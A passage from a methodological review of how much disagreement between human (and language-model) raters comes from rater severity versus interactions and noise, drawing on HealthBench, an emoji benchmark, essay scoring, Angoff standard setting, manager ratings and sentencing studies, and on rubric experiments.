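Removing the votes of seven physicians flagged as outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement varied somewhat across 26 medical specialties, but none of the 300 comparisons between two specialties remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Physicians who graded cases in their own specialty disagreed about as often as those who didn't. This last test is weak because the dataset doesn't record physicians' specialties, which had to be inferred from the cases each physician received.

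HealthBench also labels its cases by theme, category and the aspect of behaviour that a criterion tests. Adding all of these labels changed the residual variance by 0.12%. A classifier that used numerical representations of the full text was no better than chance at predicting which cases the physicians would disagree on. One that used simple features, such as response length, was slightly better than chance.

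The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether a response passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. Its wording had a small effect on disagreement. Three language models classified the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a judgement about what a response ought to do). Physicians disagreed more on criteria that more of the models called normative, and an increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised the odds of disagreement by about 22%. Together with the length of the criterion and of the response, it accounted for 1.2% of the variation. The three models often classified the criteria differently, which makes this result less certain. All 34 criteria also come from one benchmark, so the analysis can't show what effect a very different rubric would have.

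Among the factors defined without the graders' own votes, missing information had the largest effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Uncertainty was reducible if the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer.

| Type of prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
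| Irreducible uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high with reducible uncertainty as with none (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). Irreducible uncertainty made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians can agree that a response should admit what medicine doesn't know, but fill in a missing age or medication list in different ways. A second set of tags showed a similar pattern, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases with too little context and 25.8% of those with enough.

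However, the missing context wasn't assigned at random, and prompts that lack context may come with criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the response asked for the right details. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement of HealthBench's seven groups, at 30.0%. The regression, as the paper describes it, doesn't adjust for the criterion. An experiment that added the missing details to the same prompts would show how much disagreement their absence causes.

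Reducible uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the disagreement is structural. The low percentage is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because each case has only two graders, and whether they disagree depends heavily on which two physicians were assigned. Suppose half of the cases had a 10% chance of disagreement and half had a 34% chance. Knowing exactly which cases were which would explain only about 8% of the variance in actual disagreements. A feature can therefore more than triple the risk of disagreement and still leave over 90% of the variance unexplained, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much disagreement a better prompt or rubric could prevent.

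Physicians also disagreed more about middling responses than about clearly good or bad ones. Part of this is true by definition, because the analysis measured quality by the share of physicians who passed the response, and a response that splits two graders necessarily scores one half. When the analysis left out the case's own votes, the relationship between quality and disagreement explained 3.0% of the variation. A slightly stricter standard also changes the verdict mainly on borderline responses, so some of the apparent interaction there may be severity.

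### Three raters and eight systems

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight AI models responded to each sentence with one to five emojis to express its emotion. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated all eight replies to 290 Bangla sentences, from 1 to 5, on how well they captured the emotion. This produced 6,960 ratings, with none missing.

| Source | Share of variance | What it looks like |
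|---|---|---|
| Rater | 29.1% | One rater gives higher marks throughout |
| Sentence × rater | 22.9% | A rater marks up all eight replies to one sentence |
| System × rater | about 3.5% | A rater favours one model throughout |
| Residual | 32.6% | A rater likes one particular reply, or slips |
| Sentence | 7.3% | All raters mark up the replies to one sentence |
| Sentence × system | about 4.6% | All raters see that one model did well on one sentence |

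The two approximate figures follow from other numbers in the paper, which does not report them directly. Systems have no share of the variance of their own because the analysis treats them as fixed.

Raters differed widely in severity here, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Disagreement of all kinds makes up 88% of the variance, and severity accounts for a third of that disagreement, compared with 4% in HealthBench. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three people. The rater component is 0.57, with a standard error of 0.58 by Shavelson and Webb's formula. Still, a 95% interval that assumes normally distributed severity starts at about 0.16, roughly a tenth of the variance. Such a wide gap between three raters would have been surprising if raters like these differed in severity as little as the physicians did.

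The system × rater interaction distorts the comparison of the eight models, although it has the smallest share of variance in the table. Rater severity and the sentence × rater interaction do not distort it, because each rater scored all eight models on every sentence.

An analysis of variance tests whether the eight systems differ by dividing the mean square for systems, 11.85, by the mean square expected if all were equally good. Sadab and Sakhawat show that the result depends on the choice of denominator. If only these three raters' opinions matter, the denominator is the residual mean square, 0.64. The ratio is then 18.62, and the differences between systems are highly significant. But if the three raters stand in for Bangla speakers in general, the denominator must also account for each rater happening to favour some systems, which gives even equally good systems different averages.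 The system × rater mean square, 20.25, includes that extra variation. Dividing by it gives a ratio of 0.59, which is no evidence of a difference.

Pairwise comparisons change in the same way. Of 28 pairs of models, 19 differ significantly when the sentences are treated as the sample, but none do when the raters are. Most papers on AI evaluation use the first method, averaging the raters' scores and then testing across items.

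More sentences would barely help, because the system × rater variance shrinks only when there are more raters. Sadab and Sakhawat give a generalisability coefficient of 0.336 for the present design. Their variance components imply that even unlimited sentences would raise it only to about 0.35 with three raters. They calculate that, with 290 sentences, a coefficient of 0.8 would require 27 raters and 0.9 would require 70.

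Even those numbers look optimistic. The standard estimate of the system component subtracts the system × rater mean square from the system mean square and divides by the number of ratings per model, which gives (11.85 − 20.25)/870, or about −0.01. (The full formula has two more terms, which hardly change the result.) Negative estimates are by convention set to zero, which makes the generalisability coefficient zero too. The published 0.336 matches the result of treating all the variance in the eight models' averages, 0.012, as real differences between models. But if the models were equally good, raters' preferences for particular models and other errors would be expected to produce a variance of about 0.024, which is more than the averages show.

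The models may differ in quality even though the estimated system component is zero, because with so few raters its 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.04. Eight raters might be enough for a coefficient of 0.8 if the true value is about 0.04, but no number would be enough if it is zero. The pilot therefore shows that three raters are too few, but not how many are needed.

The ranking confirms how fragile the comparison is. Gemma-3-27B comes first with all three raters. Without the first rater, Claude-3-Haiku wins, and without the third, Mistral-Large wins and Claude-3-Haiku comes last. (The paper's abstract claims that removing any rater changes the winner, but removing the second leaves Gemma-3-27B on top.)

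Part of the system × rater interaction comes from raters' different taste for emojis. One rater gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09, and the third gave none. The best and worst models were 0.34 points apart and differed by more than two emojis per reply. A model that used many emojis therefore had a large advantage with one rater and little or none with the others. This taste is stable, so a developer could measure it and decide whether to count it. It need not reflect how well the emojis express the emotion.

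A large system × rater interaction does less harm when one system is much better. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored simulated consultations by an AI and by human audiologists. The AI's average advantage was 0.64 points with one rater and 2.34 with another, but all four raters put the AI first. The AI got the higher score in 107 of the 115 pairs in which one rater scored both consultations for the same case.

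### Four experts with very different standards

Raters differed even more in severity in *Too Late to Prune*, where the four raters of the teams' product proposals had averages from 3.05 to 5.36. The harshest and the most lenient were both industry experts, with the two doctoral researchers in between, so the experts didn't share a standard despite their common profession. All four raters used the same rubric, which described each quality, but they still applied different standards.

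A model of the scores for single proposals, which already allows for the task and for the kind of AI access that a team had, gives these components:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.208 | 10% |
| Proposal within a team | 0.084 | 4% |
| Rater | 1.089 | 54% |
| Residual | 0.629 | 31% |

This report calculated the shares from the paper's estimates. Severity accounts for over half of the total variance and 63% of the disagreement, more than interactions and noise combined. These figures contradict any general rule that severity is minor, but they come from four raters, who were judging human teams' work rather than a model's direct output.

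Yet the differences in severity barely affected the experiment. Its main finding is that teams that had the AI while gathering ideas scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it only while selecting among them. The harshest and most lenient raters were 2.31 points apart, more than six times that difference, but this cancelled out because all four raters scored every submission. All four scored the first group higher, and dropping any one rater leaves a difference of between 0.30 and 0.42 points. Correcting the scores for severity did not change the comparison between teams.

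Rater severity affects the proposals' absolute scores. For an average over the four raters, the generalisability coefficient for proposals is about 0.65, and the dependability index is about 0.40. The ranking is therefore moderately reliable, but a proposal's score depends heavily on who was on the panel. If a company had funded every proposal that scored at least 4, the harshest rater, deciding alone, would have rejected most of the proposals that the most lenient rater accepted.

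How much rater severity affects a result also depends on the study's design. If there had been 30 teams in each group and each team's work had gone to just one of the same raters, chosen at random, differences in rater severity alone would have given the difference between the groups a standard error of about 0.27. An effect of 0.36 would then have been hard to distinguish from chance.

A rater's severity cancels only to the extent that it shifts all of their scores by the same amount. The harshest rater's scores had a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 0.74 for one of the doctoral researchers. Averaging the four scores gives the rater with the wider spread more influence on the ranking, and subtracting each rater's mean does not change that.

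### Other estimates, and two that mislead

Severity was small in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), where participants rated AI-generated descriptions of patients on a scale from 1 to 3. Differences in participants' strictness accounted for about 8% of the variance left after allowing for the method that generated each description. That variance also includes real differences between the descriptions, so severity's share of the disagreement must be larger than 8%.

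One extreme rater can also lower agreement in a small panel. In *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026), ten people compared two AI systems, and the low overall kappa came mainly from one rater who gave both systems scores at the bottom of the scale. Correcting for that rater's severity wouldn't help, because adding a constant to both systems' scores can't show which one the rater preferred.

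In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) attribute nearly all of the disagreement between raters to differences in how strict they were. In this large, sparse study, crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rated them on 18 qualities, with four to eight workers per conversation. An intraclass correlation that ignored who the raters were was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. A model with an effect for each rater gave values between 0.12 and 0.30. Müller and colleagues infer that differences in strictness had hidden the real differences between conversations.

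The inference doesn't work, because both coefficients count severity as error. The second includes it as a separate term in the denominator, and the first includes it in the residual. If the raters are spread over the conversations at random, the two should come out about equal however severe some raters are. Zeros beside values of up to 0.30 look more like a failure of the fitting procedure. The paper also treats Krippendorff's alpha as unaffected by severity, but alpha counts a gap between two raters' averages as disagreement even in its ordinal version. Its values, 0.14 to 0.28, agree closely with the second set. The study shows that single ratings of these conversations are unreliable, and it leaves open how much of that is due to severity. (The conversations were also between humans, with no AI involved.)

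*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that much of the disagreement is specific to the item. Its raters coded reports of AI evaluations in seven categories. In five of these, ratings varied more between items than between raters. For sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 between items and 0.31 between raters. But the paper's statistical model gives each item a single effect shared by all raters, which captures their agreement that some reports deserve a higher code than others. As with the HealthBench residual, part of what the paper describes as disagreement is agreement. A rater-by-item interaction would need a separate value for each rater on each item.

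None of these studies gives a full decomposition by rater, item and criterion, although data for one exist. In SummEval, a public collection of machine-written news summaries, three experts and five crowd workers scored 1,600 summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) analysed these scores with a many-facet Rasch model, the kind that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used to correct OpenAI's summarisation scores for rater severity. The model has effects for the summary, the rater and the criterion, but none for their interactions.

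After the model accounted for severity, its predictions still typically missed the actual scores by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. It is unknown how much of this error reflects disagreement between raters, because the error also includes summary × criterion differences that every rater may have seen, for example when a summary is fluent but gets the facts wrong.

Cong and colleagues then classed a combination of summary and criterion as hard if its average miss was above the median for all combinations. For the human raters, 57.3% of combinations involving coherence were hard, compared with 43.0% of those involving relevance. The size of the misses left after removing severity therefore depends on the criterion, and a single figure for the whole rubric does not show this.

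### When severity is minor

The three main studies disagree about the size of severity on either measure. The last column is own arithmetic.

| Study | Raters | Scale | Severity, share of all variance | Severity, share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 | Met or not met | 2% | about 4% |
| Sadab and Sakhawat | 3 | 1–5 | 29% | about 33% |
| *Too Late to Prune* | 4 | Mostly 1–7 | 54% | about 63% |

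Concrete yes-or-no questions may well reduce differences in severity between raters, because deciding whether a response told the patient to call an ambulance leaves less room for a personal standard than marking creativity out of seven. These studies can't establish that, because they also differ in the raters' profession, the task and the number of raters. A yes-or-no scale also makes differences in severity look smaller even when raters' standards differ just as much. The HealthBench figure is much better supported than the other two, though it describes physicians who applied 34 particular criteria.

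Even the physicians' differences in severity would be a serious problem if different raters scored different systems. A severity variance of 0.0043 means that physicians' pass rates have a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If one physician graded all of one model's responses and another graded all of a second model's, severity alone would typically put the two models about 9 points apart, however many responses they graded.

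Differences in severity explain little of why two HealthBench physicians disagree about a response. They also matter little for rankings from a crossed design, in which the same raters score every system, whatever standards those raters hold. Severity does matter for small panels with loosely shared standards when the scores are used as absolute marks, and it can matter for any panel if different raters score the systems being compared. HealthBench and the emoji study support the claim that interactions dominate only if interactions and momentary noise are counted together, because nobody in either study rated the same thing twice.

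## What studies of exams, workplaces and courts found

Researchers were separating the sources of variation in people's judgments long before anyone rated chatbots, in studies of school experiments, military drills, essays, managers and criminal sentences. Differences in raters' severity account for anywhere from about 2% to about half of the disagreement between raters. The older evidence therefore doesn't supply a standard figure either, but it helps explain why the figure varies so much. It also includes a well-known large interaction that is unrelated to disagreement between raters.

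### Science tasks and military drills

Brennan analyses the Californian science assessment in which adding a second rater barely improved reliability. Students did five practical tasks, such as classifying leaves and finding out why the fish in a lake were dying. Three raters each scored every student on every task from 0 to 4.

| Source | Variance | Share | Disagreement between raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
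| Student | 0.298 | 29% | no |
| Task | 0.092 | 9% | no |
| Student × task | 0.493 | 48% | no |
| Rater | 0.003 | 0.3% | yes |
| Student × rater | 0.000 | 0% | yes |
| Task × rater | 0.002 | 0.2% | yes |
| Residual | 0.148 | 14% | yes |

The student × task interaction is by far the largest component. One student does well with leaves and badly with rocks, and another does the reverse. All three raters can see this, so it isn't disagreement between them. The equivalent for AI would be one model being better at summaries and another at health advice.

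For a fair comparison with the AI studies, each student's answer to each task should count as one item. The first three rows then describe differences in quality between answers and add up to 85% of the variance. Only the remaining 15% is disagreement about the same answer. Severity makes up 2% of that disagreement, and nearly all the rest is in the residual. The data therefore fit the claim that interactions and noise outweigh severity, but the relevant figure is 0.148, not the much larger 0.493.

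Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed the same Californian data alongside four other sets.

| People tested | Tasks | Raters | Person × task, share of variance | Tasks needed for a coefficient of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 pupils, science | 2 | 2 | 82% | 23 |
| 105 pupils, mathematics | 3 | 2 | 49% | 15 |
| 120 students, Californian science | 5 | 3 | 48% | 8 |
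| 26 Navy machinists | 11 | 2 | 60% | 17 |
| 150 Marine riflemen | 35 | 2 | 55% | 35 |

In all five, rater severity and the two-way interactions with raters were zero or negligible. The military tests left raters little room to differ. Retired non-commissioned officers watched riflemen give CPR or set up a helicopter landing zone, and marked each step right or wrong. Shavelson and colleagues conclude that one well-trained rater may be enough for tests like these. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers of the AI interviewer also differed little when they checked whether something had happened.

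Even the person × task interaction may partly depend on when people were tested. In a smaller study, 26 pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October. Only 32% of the variance came from pupils being consistently better at one task than the other. Another 59% came from the combination of pupil, task and occasion, as when a pupil did better on one task in May and on the other in October. Most studies test people once, so they can't separate these two sources of variance. Cronbach and others raised this objection in 1997, and *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up from 1999, addresses it.

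### Essays and language tests

Scoring an essay leaves more room for personal standards than filling in a checklist does. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analysed 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese, who each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained examiners gave every essay an overall score from 0 to 6 and separate scores for task completion, delivery and language use. Seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the same essays after receiving the scoring guidelines and sample answers.

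Severity was the largest single source of disagreement in the examiners' overall scores, making up about 40% of it for both stories and emails. Interactions and noise together made up the other 60%. The variance for severity was 0.091 for stories and 0.096 for emails, compared with 0.059 and 0.054 for the student × examiner interaction.

The severity estimate rests on a single gap between two examiners, a little over 0.4 points according to the figures, so it is weak evidence about examiners in general. But the same two people differed much less in strictness when they scored one quality at a time. Severity accounted for 23% of their disagreement about delivery in the stories, and 8% or less for every other combination of criterion and essay type. The reason may be that an overall score leaves each examiner to decide how much each quality should count, but the study didn't test this.

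On overall scores, the models had more similar average standards than the examiners, and severity was at most 7% of their disagreement. They still disagreed more than twice as much in total, because they reacted differently to particular essays. The models weren't closer in strictness on every criterion. For task completion in the stories, severity was about 25% of their disagreement, while the estimate for the examiners was zero. With two raters and four essays per student, the generalisability coefficient for overall scores was 0.81 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models. This coefficient ignores severity, so the models got no credit for agreeing about how strict to be. (All seven models are now old, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.)

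Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, also found large differences in severity among raters of a German test for foreign university applicants. Their severity varied more from criterion to criterion than from candidate to candidate. Engelhard (1994) found significant differences in severity among raters of American schoolchildren's compositions. Both studies used many-facet Rasch models, which measure severity in log-odds, so their results can't be read as shares of variance.

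### Setting a pass mark

Experts sometimes judge the exam instead of the candidates. In the modified Angoff method, each expert estimates what percentage of barely competent candidates would get each question right. The average of all the estimates becomes the pass mark.

In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) asked ten faculty members to do this for 120 questions from a medical school exam. The judges had two hours of training and saw the students' past grades, but didn't discuss their estimates. Five language models made estimates from the same information.

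| Source | Ten faculty judges | Five model raters |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Judge | 16.4% | 2.6% |
| Question × judge, with error | 65.3% | 50.5% |

Severity here means expecting more of the barely competent student on every question. It accounts for 20% of the disagreement among the faculty and 5% among the models, and the rest is interaction and noise.

Some of the interaction in the faculty's estimates comes from differences in how widely each judge spread them. The standard deviation was 8 percentage points for one judge's estimates and 27 for another's. The two judges with the widest spread account for 46% of the total variation in estimates around each judge's own average.

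For a single estimate, the interaction is four times as large as severity. For the pass mark, severity is almost the only thing that matters. A judge's odd reactions to particular questions mostly cancel over 120 questions, whereas the judge's strictness affects every one of them. With the components in squared percentage points, the error variance of the ten-judge pass mark is

52.64/10 + 209.50/(10 × 120) = 5.26 + 0.17 = 5.44

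Differences in the judges' severity therefore produce 97% of the error. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the typical error only from 2.33 percentage points to 2.31, while doubling the number of judges would reduce it to 1.65. If a single judge had set the pass mark, it could have been anywhere from 59% to 81%.

The two panels' average pass marks were only 0.2 points apart, and the same 52 of 73 students passed under both. The models' estimates also correlated somewhat more strongly with the share of students who answered each question correctly (0.55, compared with 0.44 for the faculty). Kassab and colleagues didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance, and the share covers the whole class, not just the barely competent students.

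Model raters can agree and still be wrong, since they may share training data and make the same mistakes. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more closely with one another than with experts' ratings. They were also a poor guide to how much pupils learned, and combining ratings from several models gave an even poorer guide.

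### Ratings of managers

Workplace ratings have produced some of the highest estimates of idiosyncratic rater effects, meaning variation in ratings that comes from the individual rater. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two datasets, one of 2,350 managers and one of 2,142. Each manager received ratings on three qualities from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The individual rater accounted for 62% of the variance in the first dataset and 53% in the second, while the manager's general performance accounted for only 13% and 14%.

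These figures can include severity as well as interactions, so they are weaker evidence for interactions than they look. If a boss rates only one manager and gives her low marks, the boss may be harsh with everyone or may have a low opinion of her in particular, and the scores would be the same either way. Separating the two requires raters who have each scored several people.

*The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, compares the main earlier studies and shows how often their designs mix different effects. In Greguras and Robie (1998), severity and the rater × manager interaction together account for 28% of the variance in supervisors' ratings, but their shares can't be separated. O'Neill and colleagues (2015) estimated them separately, attributing 23% of the variance to severity and 25% to the interaction. Another 2% came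 from raters being strict about particular qualities, and 21% was residual. Severity therefore accounted for about a third of the disagreement, a much less one-sided result than the 62% might suggest.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the "idiosyncratic" part belongs only to individual raters or partly to the groups they belong to, such as bosses or peers. Mount and colleagues claimed in 1998 that two peers agree no more than a peer and a boss do. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues disputed this in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (2010). Their model attributed 58% of the variance to individual raters and 22% to their groups.

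Jackson and colleagues tried to estimate all of these effects at once, using data on 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 managers from several other British firms. For scores on a single quality, the effects of individual raters accounted for only 17% of the variance in the first sample and 6% in the second. Differences between groups of raters, such as bosses and peers, accounted for 53% and 31%. These group differences included severity, because some groups gave higher marks to everyone, and an interaction, because bosses and peers favoured different managers. In the first sample, severity accounted for 28% of the variance and the interaction for 26%.

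The study gives better evidence about groups than about how severe individual raters are. The second sample had 2,636 raters for 342 managers, so most raters can have rated only one manager. A low score from one of those raters could reflect a harsh standard or a low opinion of the manager, and the scores provide no way to tell which, so estimates of their severity depend heavily on the statistical model.

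Whether group differences count as error depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants one verdict that bosses, peers and subordinates would all support, the reliability in the first sample could be as low as 0.31. If it values each group's separate view, the reliability is at least 0.81. An AI developer who collects ratings from physicians and patients faces the same choice.

### Judges and underwriters

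*Noise*, the book that supplied the terms level noise and pattern noise, discusses a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Level noise and pattern noise each had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, so differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for about half of the disagreement.

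The 208 judges give a far better estimate of severity than any panel of two or three raters can. There were no federal sentencing guidelines at the time, so the judges had nothing like a shared rubric to align their general standards. Since each judge sentenced each offender once, the pattern noise also includes occasion noise.

The book's other well-known example is an insurance company whose underwriters set premiums for the same customers. The typical gap between two underwriters was 55% of the average of their two premiums, while executives had expected about 10%. Underwriters can therefore disagree widely without anyone noticing, but we can't tell from the gap between two premiums whether one underwriter always charges more or does so only for that customer.

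### Why severity's share varies

The table collects the studies that allow a comparison. The shares come from the published components by simple arithmetic.

| Study | Raters and task | Severity, share of all variance | Interactions and noise, share of all variance | Severity, share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan | 3 raters, science tasks | 0.3% | 14% | 2% |
| Kassab and colleagues | 10 faculty judges, exam questions | 16% | 65% | 20% |
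| O'Neill and colleagues | Job performance | 23% | 48% | 32% |
| Song and colleagues | 2 examiners, emails, overall score | 8% | 13% | 40% |
| Song and colleagues | 2 examiners, stories, overall score | 13% | 18% | 42% |
| Sentencing study in *Noise* | 208 judges, 16 cases | not calculated | not calculated | about 50% |
| Song and colleagues | 7 model raters, emails, overall score | 0% | 44% | 0% |
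| Kassab and colleagues | 5 model raters, exam questions | 3% | 51% | 5% |
| Song and colleagues | 7 model raters, stories, overall score | 4% | 46% | 7% |

In these studies, severity never clearly accounts for more than half of the disagreement, although it did among the four raters in *Too Late to Prune*. Its share is still far from negligible among human raters, except in the science tasks.

Training and clear rubrics are the usual explanation for the low figure for the science raters. Brennan presumes that they kept the raters' scores close, and contrasts this result with studies by Starch and Elliot in 1912 and 1913, which found a wide range of grades for high-school essays and geometry answers. These studies are too different for the comparison to show how much the training contributed. The medical faculty also had training and a shared definition of the barely competent student, but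 still disagreed a great deal. They had to imagine a student's performance, whereas the science raters had written answers to score.

The scale also affects how raters can disagree. A checklist of steps gives them few ways to differ, while a percentage from 0 to 100 lets them differ both in their average score and in how widely they spread their scores. Differences in spread count as interaction.

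Third, the shares depend on how much the scores are averaged first. In the figures from O'Neill and colleagues, general strictness and strictness about the particular quality together make up 35% of the disagreement about one quality. If a company averaged over a very large number of qualities, the residual and the strictness about particular qualities would average out, and general strictness would make up 23/(23 + 25), or 48%, of the remaining disagreement. The effect is stronger for the pass mark, because averaging over questions also removes the question × judge interaction. A paper that analyses single scores and one that analyses averages can therefore report very different shares for the same raters.

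Rating managers on more qualities helps less than it seems to if raters barely distinguish between the qualities. In both samples that Jackson and colleagues analysed, managers' strengths and weaknesses on particular qualities accounted for less than 3% of the variance. Thorndike complained in 1920 that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". A rater's general opinion of a manager affects the scores for every quality, so averaging those scores doesn't remove that opinion, however many qualities the company includes.

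When the work being rated is more similar in quality, severity accounts for a larger share of the total variance but the same share of the disagreement. If the Californian answers had varied only a tenth as much in quality and the raters had behaved as before, disagreement would have risen from 15% of the total variance to 63%, but severity would still have accounted for 2% of that disagreement.

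### What carries over to AI outputs

The pass-mark result applies directly when a developer reports a model's average score as an absolute figure. In that case, differences in how severely the raters score remain, no matter how many replies they rate.

The person × task interaction has an equivalent in AI evaluation, where differences between models depend on the prompt. The remedy is similar, with more prompts taking the place of more tasks. Developers can also generate several replies to the same prompt to distinguish a model's lasting weakness on that prompt from one unlucky reply, whereas a school can't easily ask a pupil to repeat an experiment under the same conditions.

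Workplace figures are a poorer guide to how much raters of AI outputs will disagree. A boss and a subordinate see a manager do different things, so their ratings can differ even if both report accurately what they saw, whereas raters of the same chatbot reply all have the same evidence. Workplace raters may also be influenced by having to keep working with the manager or by concern for the manager's career, which don't apply when rating a chatbot.

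The exam findings come from conditions that open-ended AI evaluation often lacks. Brennan notes that raters tend to agree when every student does the same tasks under well-defined scoring rules, but tend to agree much less when students choose their own topics or hand in portfolios. Applying a general rubric for "helpfulness" to thousands of unrelated requests is more like scoring portfolios than scoring the same tasks for every student.

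The advice that one trained rater may be enough therefore needs checking before it is applied to other rating tasks. In the Californian data, 85% of the variance in a single rater's scores reflected differences between the answers. By the same calculation, the share was about 39% for the physicians in HealthBench and 12% for the raters of emojis.

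## Experiments that changed the rubric

A decision study treats the variance components as fixed and calculates how many raters are needed to average them out. Rewriting the rubric is usually cheaper than hiring more raters, and better wording might reduce the components themselves.

The cleanest test would be to assign raters at random to the old or new rubric, have both groups score the same items, and compare the variance components. Most published comparisons don't do this. Many report a single agreement figure for each rubric, and much of the recent work uses models instead of people as raters.

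### What each change should reduce

| Change | Components it should reduce | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer descriptions of each score | Severity, rater × criterion | Raters put the line between a 4 and a 5 in the same place |
| Separate scores instead of an overall one | Item × rater | Raters no longer decide for themselves how much each quality counts |
| Yes/no questions | Rater × criterion, and interactions that come from how raters use the scale | Raters answer narrower questions and can't spread their scores more or less widely |
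| Criteria written for one prompt | Item × rater, item × rater × criterion | The author decides in advance what a good answer to this prompt contains |

To illustrate the second row, suppose one reply is accurate but cold and another is warm but vague. Two raters agree on this, but one cares more about accuracy and the other about warmth, so their overall scores rank the replies in opposite orders. If they instead score each quality separately and the developer combines the scores with fixed weights, that disagreement disappears. Halo can remain, because the same person still scores every quality.

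General wording can't do much about the last row, because a criterion such as "answers the question fully" leaves each rater to work out what a full answer to the particular question would include.

### Clearer descriptions

Educational research mostly supports rubrics. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, cite Jonsson and Svingby's review *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007) for the finding that teachers mark more reliably with a rubric. The review also found that raters using a rubric agreed more with their own earlier marks than with other people's. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, conclude that rubrics can lead people to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways. They consider the clarity of a rubric's language a central concern and call for more rigorous studies.

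Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment had the opposite result. More than 300 students, many of them practising teachers, each marked one of two essays on economic globalisation out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one that divided the marks among five criteria. One essay was polished but didn't answer the question. The other answered it fully but contained 20 deliberate language errors.

| Raters and essay | Standard deviation without rubric | Standard deviation with rubric |
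|---|---|---|
| Education students, polished essay | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Education students, correct essay | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Business students, polished essay | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Business students, correct essay | 12.6 | 14.9 |

Marks for the same essay became more spread out in all four groups. The raters also seem to have applied the rubric loosely. The polished essay cited nothing, yet it averaged 8.65 out of 15 for citations, and at least one rater gave it 22.

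The total scores varied widely partly because raters who were generous on one criterion tended to be generous on the others. For the correct essay, the standard deviations of the scores on the five criteria ran from 3.2 to 5.0. If each rater's scores on those criteria had been unrelated, the totals would have had a standard deviation of about 9.4, but the actual figure was 14.9. Since each rater marked only one essay, the data aren't enough to tell whether the generous raters were lenient in general or liked this essay.

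Almost none of the raters had been trained to use this rubric. They also all used it in their second round of marking, when average marks fell by 9 to 14 points, so some of the change may come from reading more critically the second time. The experiment is good evidence that giving raters a rubric isn't enough to make them agree, but weaker evidence that the rubric increased their disagreement.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

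In Sweden, grades decide who gets into upper-secondary school and university. *Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) describes agreement between teachers' grades there as low and earlier attempts to raise it as unsuccessful. Analytic grading, in which teachers judge the parts of a student's performance separately, did seem to help. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) compared it with holistic grading, in which teachers form one overall judgement. Agreement was 66% with analytic grading (Cohen's kappa 0.60) and 46% with holistic grading (kappa 0.41).

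That is a large difference, but it may not come from a reduction in interactions, as the theory would suggest. The rank correlation was 0.94 with holistic grading and 0.97 with analytic grading, so teachers in both groups ranked the students in nearly the same order, and analytic grading had few interactions to remove. It probably helped mainly by bringing teachers closer on the boundaries between grades, which is largely a matter of severity.

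The scores from the two examiners of Chinese essays fit this explanation, because differences in severity accounted for a much smaller share of their disagreement on nearly every separate criterion than on overall scores. If the aim is only to rank items in a crossed design, such a gain won't help much.

### Yes/no checklists

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turned each criterion into a list of yes/no questions. People divided a criterion such as fluency into parts and wrote a question for each part, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. A language model then added variations and more detailed questions and filtered out the unsuitable ones. An item's score is the share of questions answered "yes".

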